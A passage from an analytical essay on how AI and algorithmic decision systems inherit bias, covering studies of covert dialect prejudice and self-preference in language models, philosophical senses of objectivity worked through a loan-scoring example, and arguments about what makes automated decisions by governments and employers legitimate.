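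There is also good evidence that the text a model is first trained on affects its political lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three families of models whose training data are public. Every dataset contained between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88), and most base models already showed this pattern. This is only a correlation, over a small number of issues. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also reports a slight political lean in base models but treats its source as an open question.

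The two findings are compatible, because a model could get a general political lean from the web and a preference for particular countries from post-training. Post-training data can also add to the lean. In OLMo 3, the one model whose data Ceron and colleagues could follow through both stages, the most lopsided dataset was the set of example answers used in post-training. So makers' choices affect a model's politics, but the evidence doesn't show that models reflect their makers' own ideology.

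### Prejudice that post-training leaves in place

Post-training can remove a prejudice from what a model says openly without removing it from the model's decisions. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave 12 now outdated models short texts in African American English or standard American English, often with the same meaning, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. For example, one writer says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other says "I am so happy".

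The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of the speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Dialect alone changed the models' answers, though the percentages do not predict real verdicts because no court decides cases this way.

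When asked directly about African Americans, the same models were mostly positive. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the traits that the model openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The score for traits it associated with the dialect stayed at about −1.1 and did not change significantly. In this comparison, human feedback widened the gap between the open and hidden attitudes only by improving the open ones, and did not make the hidden prejudice worse, as people sometimes say it did.

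Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People recognize open racism, so developers filter it out and raters mark it down. Far fewer people know about prejudice against a dialect. Raters can also correct only the prejudice that appears in the answers they are shown, and the usual collections of ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

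*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in eight models. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 responded that it was unanswerable 98% of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype. The researchers then asked the models to pair each word in a list with one of two names or groups. A model scores 1 if it gives Julia all the words about weddings and Ben all the words about offices, and 0 if it gives each of them the same share of both kinds of words. The models showed stereotyped associations on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

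The associations also affected decisions. When GPT-4 had to recommend a secretarial job to one candidate and an executive job to the other, it tended to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate rather than the White one.

Some of this may be an artefact of the tests. The strongest racial associations appeared with the words "black" and "dark", which have gloomy meanings unrelated to race, and they were weaker with African names. The job test also forces a choice between two people, which can magnify a slight leaning, as in Rozado's comparisons. In the résumé audits, where models judged applicants for the same job, many recent models favoured Black candidates. A model could easily show these racial associations and still favour Black candidates, so an employer can't rely on a single test.

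Newer models do not clearly avoid the problem. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a medical study from May 2026, used a similar word test and found an average score of 0.38. Larger models scored higher, with GPT-4o at 0.45 and a very small Qwen model at 0.22. The test measured word associations, not medical decisions, but the result is evidence against the hope that models will automatically lose their stereotypes as they become more capable.

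This limits what an employer can learn by asking a model for its opinions. All ten models that Guey and colleagues tested agreed that candidates with employment gaps are equally capable, but any of them might still score résumés with gaps lower.

### Biases that nobody held

In the cases so far, one can usually identify people who held the prejudice first, such as the writers whose contempt for African American English ended up on the web. But language models also tend to prefer text written by language models, and that preference is much harder to trace to anyone.

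Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. After the researchers adjusted for measurable writing features, such as length and tone, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%.

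That figure is the probability that the model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human-written one. A gap of 82 points means the model picks its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. A gap of 67 points means roughly 84% against 16%. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none. The three models that Xu and colleagues checked against human judges often chose their own summary even when the judges thought the human one was better.

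In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Telling the models to ignore who or what wrote the text reduced their preference for their own output, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o.

Even if every applicant uses AI, the choice of tool can still affect their chances. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 combinations of a candidate and a job, and nine of those models score them out of 10, with no human-written letters included. When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's highest, at 0.45 points above average, and a small Llama model's lowest, at 0.53 below. With the CV attached, the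 largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Even so, in the worst pairing of writing tools, about 1.8 of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the tool they had used.

These effects are much smaller than those in the résumé-summary tests, probably because the evaluators had a whole CV to consider and every letter came from an AI. The two models that wrote the weakest letters are ones people can run free on their own laptops, so the bias may mainly hurt applicants who don't pay for a better model. Outside hiring, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models choosing between items such as products or academic papers favoured those with AI-written descriptions more often than people did.

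The cause is still in dispute. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing. Pagan and colleagues find that ordinary features of style, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement, explain most of the pattern in their data. If style is the cause, human raters may have contributed by rewarding a certain kind of polished prose in post-training, although they were rating a chatbot's answers and not job applicants.

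This makes "inherit" a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that someone had a bias and passed it on, as the medical school's selectors did in the 1980s. The models' preference for AI-written text is inherited only in the wider sense that it results from how people built and trained them. Outputs can be biased in this way even if neither the makers nor the records were, and the applicants harmed may belong to any race or sex. The employer may still be to blame, since it could have run a test like Xu and colleagues' before using the model to reject anyone.

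## Which claims of objectivity survive

A biased output may still be objective in some sense of the word. Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses and argues that none of them reduces to another. In all of them, people who call a result objective mean that others should trust it. The four senses that matter most for AI-assisted decisions are that the same input always gives the same output, that no individual's whim decides the result, that the output matches the facts, and that no value judgement went into it. But a seller can show that a system is objective in one of these senses and leave buyers to assume the rest.

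Suppose a bank uses a formula, fitted to its past loans, to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. It lends to anyone who scores 0.80 or more. Dana belongs to a group with few loans in the records, and the formula underestimates everyone in that group by 0.15. Her real chance of repaying is 0.85, but she scores 0.70 and the bank turns her down.

### Consistency and freedom from whim

If Dana applies again tomorrow with the same details, she will score 0.70 again. This consistency is a valuable kind of objectivity. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that inconsistent decisions treat similar people differently and make it hard for anyone to plan. If Dana knew that paying off a credit card would raise her score to 0.80, she could pay it off and reapply.

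But consistency does not reduce inherited bias, since the formula takes 0.15 off her group every time. A rule can also be consistent and pointless, like that of the hypothetical coach in the same chapter who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. And some AI systems are not even consistent. In the audit by Ul Haq and colleagues, two language models produced shortlists that changed from run to run.

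The formula also prevents a loan officer who dislikes Dana from lowering her score. The historian Lorraine Daston calls this kind of objectivity aperspectival, meaning free of any individual's point of view. In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, she traces it to the moral and aesthetic philosophy of the late eighteenth century. It spread to the natural sciences only in the mid-nineteenth century, when scientists began to work with many more colleagues in laboratories and international commissions. The modern sense of "objectivity" entered the dictionaries of the major European languages only around 1850, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science.

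Daston and Peter Galison describe a related ideal, mechanical objectivity, in which scientists replaced their own judgement with fixed routines and recording instruments. Trust in procedures took the place of trust in individual scientists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. Officials made the same change. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter studied British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers, and concluded that administrators turn to numbers when they are weak. Officials without enough standing to rely on their own judgement need a calculation that outsiders can inspect.

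A fixed procedure removes the quirks of individuals but not the prejudices they share. Suppose ten loan officers rate Dana. Some are in a good mood and some in a bad one, but all of them take 0.15 off her rating because of her group. Averaging their ratings largely cancels the effect of mood but leaves the 0.15 deduction. Training a model on the ratings has much the same effect. Douglas adds that a fixed procedure also reflects values, because somebody chose which facts count and where the threshold lies. Similarly, a multiple-choice test gets the same mark whoever grades it, but that mark depends on the questions and answer key somebody wrote.

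So the bank can truthfully say that its score is consistent and that no loan officer's mood affected it. Neither claim is much help to Dana, who wants to know whether the score is right.

### Does it matter where a score came from?

A probability matches the facts if events happen about as often as it predicts. For a score of 0.70, this means that about 70% of the people who receive it repay. Someone who argues that Dana's score must be wrong because biased people or biased records produced it seems to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin.

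Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against smoking bans elsewhere. The argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Similarly, a credit score built by a bigot might still predict repayment well.

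A claim is not false, or even probably false, just because biased people made it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

But the argument from inherited bias can rest on a weaker claim, that the origin of the score removes a reason to believe it. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking his word for it, although the CIA could still be listening. Boudry argues that origin becomes irrelevant only when there is solid independent support for the claim. Origin matters when the process that produced a belief would probably have produced it whether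 or not it was true.

This reply also works against people who defend the score. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who can't evaluate a move it recommends trusts the move because of how the program searches, which is also reasoning from origin. A bank that asks people to trust its score because it fitted the score to thousands of loans can't then object when Dana asks what was wrong with those loans.

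Knowing that a source is biased can also be more informative than knowing that it is unreliable. A Magic 8 Ball's errors go in no particular direction, but if Dana learns that the formula underestimates her group, she has reason to think her own score is too low.

### Checking against repayment

The bank can settle much of this by checking whether borrowers repaid. Suppose that 1,200 people with scores near 0.80 got loans, and 990 of them, or 82.5%, repaid. That is close to the predicted 80%. But 1,000 of these borrowers came from the majority, and 800 of them repaid, as predicted. The other 200 came from Dana's group, and 190 of them, or 95%, repaid. The score is accurate for the majority but 15 percentage points too low for her group, which the bank would have missed if it had checked only the total.

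Actual repayment is an independent check on the formula. If nearly everyone in Dana's group repays, the predicted repayment rate was too low, whatever the formula's creators believed.

But the bank refused everyone who scored 0.70, so it can't see how they would have done, just as an employer can't with its rejected applicants. It could assume the same 15-point error applies to them, but the formula's error might be different at lower scores.

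To find out, the bank could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Say each loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $400 if not, so the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. It lends to 100 people from each group who scored 0.70. In the majority, 70 repay, and the bank loses $5,000. In Dana's group, 85 repay, and the bank earns $2,500. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred such trials. For a net cost of $2,500, the bank has learned that it was turning away profitable customers. But people who can't repay may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

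A cheaper method is to check whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. Douglas uses the term "convergent objectivity" for cases where different methods produce the same result, and warns that the agreement means little unless the methods are independent. People who found a loan elsewhere are probably not typical of those the bank refused, and if the other lender used the same score, it will have refused many of the same people.

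Even a score that passes all these checks can inherit an injustice. If employers discriminate against Dana's group, its members may earn less and so be less likely to repay. A score that reflects this is accurate, but it passes the effects of the discrimination on to borrowers. The lender can also help cause the defaults it predicts, because charging low scorers a higher interest rate makes them more likely to default. So evidence can support the claim that a score is accurate, but accuracy doesn't show that the score is free of moral bias.

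### When the only check is another opinion

Essay grading has no later outcome, like loan repayment, to check the marks against. Software that grades essays typically learns from marks that teachers gave to earlier ones, and the usual test is whether it gives new essays the marks that teachers would. If teachers mark down a dialect, software that does the same will pass. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that human judgement is unavoidable where no objective truth about the target is available, and that training software on past judgements can give those judgements a "veneer" of objectivity.

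Adding more teachers helps somewhat. If twenty teachers independently give an essay the same grade, the grade probably doesn't depend on one person's taste. But they may share a prejudice, as the ten loan officers did. Hiding students' names keeps some prejudices from affecting grades, but not a prejudice against a dialect, because teachers can still see the dialect in the writing.

People can sometimes show that a grade is wrong without knowing the right one. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that produced meaningless essays full of long words. Commercial grading software gave them high marks. Everyone could agree that nonsense doesn't deserve a high mark, so the test exposed a failure in the software. No similar test shows that an ordinary essay deserves a B rather than a C.

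Most hiring systems learn from recruiters' decisions, so they are closer to essay grading than to lending. Where the labels come from matters a great deal, because the score has no other basis.

### Can a score be free of values?

The claim that no value judgement went into a score is the hardest to defend. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson concludes that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could not, in principle, build a value-free algorithm for decisions about people.

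Many formulas fit the same loan records but give different results for Dana, so engineers need assumptions beyond the records to choose between them. Defenders of value-free science argue that these assumptions can come from standards that aim only at truth, such as accuracy and simplicity.

Johnson answers that such standards can carry social values. In 1992, US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with one recommended dose for everyone. This was simple, but it treated men's metabolism as the standard. Twenty years later, research showed that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

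Johnson's other argument, from inductive risk, goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner in 1953. Any prediction may be wrong, and how sure one needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that detects people and is right 75% of the time may be good enough for switching on office lights, but it would be intolerable in a self-driving car. Like an employer's cut-off for interviews, the bank's 0.80 cut-off depends on how it weighs its mistakes, and the bank counts only its own money. If the bank also counted a $100 loss to each good borrower it refused, it would lend to anyone whose chance of repaying was above two-thirds, and Dana would get her loan even with a score of 0.70.

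Values affect the score before the bank picks a cut-off, even if 0.70 is treated as only a probability. To calculate it, somebody first had to decide what counts as failing to repay. If being 90 days late counts, Dana's probability will differ from what it would be if only people who never pay count. Rudner also argued that stating a probability means accepting a claim that may itself be wrong, with consequences of its own. Johnson allows that there may be some room for value-free calculation of probabilities, but points out that most systems go on to classify people. Choosing between fairness measures that cannot all hold at once is another value judgement.

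Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that such judgements are unavoidable in practice but thinks Johnson's argument from the limits of evidence is too quick. Accuracy alone can justify some design choices. A very flexible formula can fit a few hundred loans perfectly but predict new ones badly, so engineers with little data have good reason to prefer a simpler one. Sterkenburg's main example is a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits. Its designers built in the knowledge that a digit stays the same when it moves slightly across the page, which helps make the program accurate. They chose their measure of error partly because it made the mathematics workable. The evidence didn't require that choice, but it is hard to see anything political in it.

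Sterkenburg's distinction seems right, and it limits what critics can conclude. If "value-laden" covers mathematical convenience as well as racial prejudice, showing that a score is value-laden doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. Critics also have to identify which value went into the score and explain how it affected Dana.

Other philosophers think that neutrality is worth approximating. Douglas rejects value-free reasoning as an ideal but defends a more modest one, detachment, which means never letting values take the place of evidence. A bank can demand strong evidence of repayment because it can't afford losses and still be detached, but not if it lowers its estimate for Dana's group because it would rather not have them as customers. Douglas also describes a neutral position that balances a range of reasonable values, such as local jobs against environmental harm. This doesn't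 help when one side is indefensible, since nobody should look for a midpoint between racism and its rejection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that being in the middle is not evidence for a position.

### Government demands for neutral AI

The US government has begun to require neutrality in the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two conditions for these models. They must be truthful and prioritize objectivity when users ask for facts, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The order covers only federal purchases of language models, so it doesn't regulate a private bank's credit score.

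Of the two conditions, agencies can often test truthfulness against facts, but testing neutrality requires someone to decide what counts as neutral. The order partly decides this by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Many people would dispute that label, and models from different regions already differ in which politicians they praise. China's rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" rather than to be neutral, and also require measures against discrimination.

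The American order is more workable in its details than its title suggests. It forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and companies can comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results. This is feasible because a company can publish the value judgements it knows it made, even though nobody can build a model without making any.

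### How the look of objectivity protects a decision

When Dana complains, the bank may answer that the score is objective. That is true in the sense that the bank uses the same formula for everyone, but her complaint is that the formula is wrong about people like her. The answer will persuade her, or a judge, only if they assume that a formula used for everyone is right about everyone. Critics call hiding discrimination behind mathematics "bias laundering", according to Santa Clara University's *On Biased Humans and Algorithms*.

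Secrecy makes claims of objectivity harder to test. Sonia Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law can fail to address discrimination by algorithms because they are surrounded by secrecy and talk of objectivity. Many algorithms are proprietary, so the people they harm struggle to examine them in court.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much damage misplaced trust in a computer can do, although it involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI. Over about twenty years, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on the software's faulty records. For most of that time, English law presumed that a computer was working properly without evidence to the contrary, and the postmasters had little access to such evidence.

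Experiments suggest that people judge discrimination more leniently when an algorithm is responsible. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues published eight studies in 2023 in which participants read about a company whose hiring discriminated by sex. When an algorithm rather than a person had made the decisions, participants were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm had prejudiced motives. An algorithm doesn't have such motives, but that has no bearing on how much harm the rejected applicants suffered or whether the company should have tested its system.

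These participants were reacting to short descriptions, and a real applicant who has been turned down for a job may be much less forgiving. Also, not everyone believes computers are impartial. In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it.

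## What gives someone the right to decide about others

Suppose a city buys a program that scores each housing benefit claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of error or fraud. If a claim scores above 70, the benefits office suspends payment until an officer has checked it. The program is accurate and flags every ethnic group at the same rate. Now suppose a clerk in the parks department gets a copy of the program, logs in to the payments system under a colleague's name, and suspends exactly the payments that the benefits office would have suspended. The results are just as fair and accurate, but the clerk had no right to suspend them.

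So fairness and accuracy can't be what gives the benefits office its right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point with the example of a skilled investor who might make better financial decisions for an impulsive friend than the friend does, but who isn't entitled to take over the friend's bank account. Asking how to make a system fair assumes that somebody may use it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, for example, that making facial recognition equally accurate for all races does not answer people who object to governments using it for oppression.

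Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt ask who holds a power, how they use it, and for what ends. They think legitimacy depends on who holds the power. If the program flagged one ethnic group too often, the city would be using its power badly, but the power would still belong to the city. Good ends don't give someone the right to hold power either. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, even though it was better for it to enforce the law against murder than not to.

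Bias can take away someone's authority if the authority came with conditions. If the law lets employers choose their staff provided they do not discriminate, an employer that rejects women through a biased screener is doing something the law never allowed. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this, but add that such conditions usually allow for some human error. Some powers have no fairness condition. A girl who gets to choose her birthday dinner, for example, can ignore what her brother wants.

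Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, tie legitimacy to results. On this kind of view, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. Bias then counts directly against legitimacy, although a biased system could still be legitimate if every alternative were worse. The parks clerk is a hard case for this view. Defenders of the view can reply that a city whose clerks behave like this will soon be badly run. That's probably true, but it doesn't seem to be the main thing wrong with what the clerk did.

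### What people believe about legitimacy

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which researchers can measure by experiment. This usage goes back to Max Weber.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the UK read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. For each topic, participants read either that officials did the work or that an AI system could do it, with advantages such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI descriptions also included a risk: the state might come to depend on the system, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

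Trust in government averaged 3.21 among people who read about officials and 3.71 among those who read only about the benefits of AI. But the second group also felt less in control, scoring 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale of lost control than the first group's average of 4.14. Among people who also read about any of the risks of AI, the average rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level in the group that read about officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

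A German experiment found much smaller differences. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 people in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and officials made the final decision. People thought citizens had slightly more influence with the council, but they rated the two processes about equally on fairness, achieving their goals and whether they accepted the decision. The experiment can't isolate the effect of AI, because a citizens' council also lets people take part directly. Choosing a site for a turbine is also rather different from stopping someone's benefit.

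People seem less bothered by AI that assists with decisions than by AI that decides alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which participants consistently saw fully automated decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

None of this can show whether a decision-maker has the right to decide. In the British experiment, an extra paragraph changed people's minds. But if nobody can challenge a real system's decisions, that is true whether or not the public knows about it. Someone who says the police have no right to use facial recognition is making a claim about the police, and an opinion poll can't refute it. As Stone and Mittelstadt point out, the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out.

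They think mistakes are especially likely with AI, because people stop questioning systems they use every day, and the systems look objective and are often secret. A majority may also be content with a system whose errors fall on a small group. Surveys are still useful to an agency that needs the public's cooperation, and to campaigners, since public disapproval can force an organisation to change.

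### Whether AI needs a new justification

Cities and employers had power over people long before they bought AI systems. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that power that is already legitimate, such as a company's legal power to hire and fire, needs no further justification. So an employer that screens applicants with AI may already have all the authority it needs.

According to Stone and Mittelstadt, Johannes Himmelreich argued in a 2023 paper that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because institutions use it in systems that were already coercive, or because it does not make the coercion more pervasive. For example, a city that could always suspend benefits now uses a program to choose which ones.

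Stone and Mittelstadt answer that a new justification is needed when a new party gains power over someone, or when an existing party gains a different kind of power, regardless of the amount of coercion. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score that US judges have used in deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on complex, opaque calculations.

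This answer is convincing when a vendor makes policy. If the vendor of the benefits program chose the cut-off of 70, it decided how many honest households would go without money while they waited for a check, and no voter or councillor gave it that job. A vendor of hiring software can affect applicants at many companies at once, which no single manager could do. The answer is weaker for changes in the kind of power, because Stone and Mittelstadt don't say how big a change has to be. A city that moves its files from paper to spreadsheets also changes how it makes decisions, but few people would say it needs a new mandate.

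*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes the case of a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. She received $130,000 for her care from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Then a vendor began using its own secret algorithm, and her funding fell to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. She sued, and the court agreed with her that the process created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions, because the vendor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given an individual reason for the result. The same secrecy would have created that risk even if the algorithm had been unbiased.

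### Consent

Private power often comes from consent, as when someone signs a contract. Consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary, meaning that people know enough about what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative.

Job applicants often lack the information and the choice that consent requires. Kistler and Bhaumik complain that they could not see what Eightfold told employers about them, so they could hardly have given informed consent to it. Even an applicant who knows all about the software has little choice if every employer in her field uses something similar. An applicant with savings can perhaps wait for a company where a person reads every résumé, but one who is behind on the rent can't. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that if legitimacy depends on consent, poor and marginalised people are the most likely to face illegitimate systems.

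Only the city pays housing benefit, so claimants have no choice of provider. Even if the city published all the program's code, they would not have consented in any meaningful sense. American law partly reflects this difference between public and private power. A government often needs a rational basis for its rules because people can't turn to a competing government, while private companies are often free to decide arbitrarily.

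Inherited bias has a fairly small effect on whether people have consented to a system's decisions. If the bias is hidden, applicants don't know what they are agreeing to, but removing it would not give them anywhere else to apply. People can also consent to a system they know is biased. A freelancer who can choose among ten job websites, knows that one ranks newcomers unfairly low, and uses it anyway has probably consented.

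Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can at best justify systems where little is at stake. In some of these cases, legitimacy is not much of a worry anyway. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of software that detects credit card fraud. US customers are usually liable for at most $50, so the bank bears most of the cost of its mistakes.

### Public reason

Most people never agreed to their government. Some philosophers therefore ask what reasonable people could agree to, as Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably endorse. Defenders of that constitution must rely on public reasons, which appeal to common sense, widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial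 science, not to a religion that other reasonable people reject. In 2018 Reuben Binns suggested that this standard could also apply to people who make decisions with algorithms.

Inherited bias can make a decision fail this standard. Suppose a screening system marks down graduates of women's colleges because it learned from past recruiters who preferred men. The employer can explain the low score, but it can't give a rejected woman a justification she could reasonably accept. An employer that doesn't know why the score was low can't justify it to her either, even if the score was unbiased.

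But public reasons leave many questions open. Suppose the city's cut-off of 70 flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 contain errors. A cut-off of 50 would flag 3,000, of which 500 contain errors. The lower cut-off would catch 200 more errors, but it would also suspend payments to 1,800 more households that had done nothing wrong. Some reasonable people would accept that to protect public money, while others would find it cruel. Shared beliefs and uncontroversial science don't settle which of them is right.

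Rawls required public reasons only for the fundamentals of a political system, where agreement is easier. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that some AI systems may now be important enough to count as fundamental. They also think public reasons may be enough in a group whose members already share many beliefs, such as some professions. The surgeons at one hospital might agree on the standards for a program that schedules their operations, but housing-benefit claimants and taxpayers probably won't agree on the cut-off.

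### Democratic authorisation

Democracy offers a way to make decisions when people continue to disagree. Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, argue that power is a problem because it lets some people decide for others, and that democracy reduces this inequality by giving everyone equal influence. Besides elections, this requires voters to know which policies they are choosing and to be able to contest what their representatives do afterwards.

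Voters can authorise the use of a program without understanding its software. Legislatures authorise insurance companies and limit what they may do, but nobody votes on individual premiums. In the same way, the city council could decide what the program should predict, how many households it may flag each month and whether payments continue during a check, and the vendor's engineers could then build it to follow those rules. If the council signed a contract for fraud software and let the vendor decide the rest, voters authorised much less than they might think, even if the program is free of bias.

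A private employer's authorisation is more general. Nobody votes on whom a company hires, but elected legislatures let companies choose their staff within the limits of discrimination law. A screener's decisions can carry the employer's authority only if they stay within those limits.

A council could also vote for a program that unfairly burdens a minority. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that equal influence does not guarantee fair results. Katyal looks to American constitutional law for a remedy. In a footnote to *Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges should examine laws more closely when prejudice against minorities stops the political process from protecting them. Katyal wants similar review for AI, because minorities can be missing from training data much as they can lack a voice in politics.

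Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test, which Rubel and colleagues also discuss, helps explain why bias matters to a democratic account. Under legitimate rule, people who lose out from a decision can regard it as tough luck. A claimant whom the city picks at random for a check can see it that way, but not one who scored 80 because prejudiced officers used to investigate people with names like hers.

No real democracy gives everyone equal influence, and people who need housing benefit probably have less than most. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. Some procedures are too unequal to give a system any legitimacy, but an imperfect vote can still give it some.

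### Three forms of automation

What a decision-maker has to justify also depends on what the software does. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan distinguish software that applies existing rules, software that copies past judgements and software that predicts a target.

Suppose a city council has decided that households with savings above $16,000 get no housing benefit, and a program applies that limit to every claim. The city has to justify the limit and show that the program follows it. Showing that a program follows a policy can be hard, because written policies are often vague. If the policy counts "regular" gifts from relatives as income, a programmer has to decide whether three gifts a year are regular, and may end up making policy without asking anyone. The program can be biased even without training data, because the rule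 itself may be biased, or the programmer's reading of it may hurt communities where relatives often help one another. The program also can't make an exception for a situation that nobody foresaw.

A job screener that learns from recruiters' decisions needs a different defence. The employer has to show that those decisions were good and that the model reaches similar ones for acceptable reasons. This form of automation is the most directly exposed to inherited bias, as the British medical school found in the 1980s. A model can also match human decisions for the wrong reasons. Essay-grading software that gives high marks to nonsense full of long words may still agree with teachers about most real essays, because good writers tend to use long words.

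The city's risk score predicts whether a claim contains an error, which is its target. Barocas and his co-authors say that in important cases the decision-maker must explain how the target serves goals that everyone affected can agree on, show that the predictions are accurate, and give people some way to change the outcome. Bias can enter through the choice of target or through the data, as when police records reflect officers' past choices of whom to check.

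How accurate such a prediction has to be is hard to say. Given one child who will be abused and one who won't, a typical program for screening child abuse reports ranks the first as higher-risk about 70% to 80% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and nobody would accept that as grounds for taking children from their parents. The chapter leaves open how much better than a coin toss is good enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough for government agencies, which must also give the public reasons for their decisions.

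Even an accurate and unbiased prediction can rest on something that shouldn't count. Many US states limit how much car insurers can consider events such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereavement can cause money trouble and so make a claim more likely, but it isn't the driver's fault.

Stone and Mittelstadt object that a decision-maker could meet all these demands and still have no right to decide. They have a point, since the parks clerk could also explain the program's target and prove its accuracy. But knowing the form of automation helps show who is really making policy. If a program applies the savings limit correctly, the council made the policy. With the risk score, whoever chose the target and the cut-off made much of the policy, and that person may work for the vendor.

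### Rule by algorithm

Suppose the council properly authorised the risk score, but over the years the program became so complicated that nobody could follow it. John Danaher worried about this kind of change in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His argument concerns the worry that nobody can understand how such systems reach their results, which he distinguishes from the worry that they collect data secretly.

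Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. This is efficient, and the workers know why the company does it, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's help. Danaher fears that the same thing could happen in government. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

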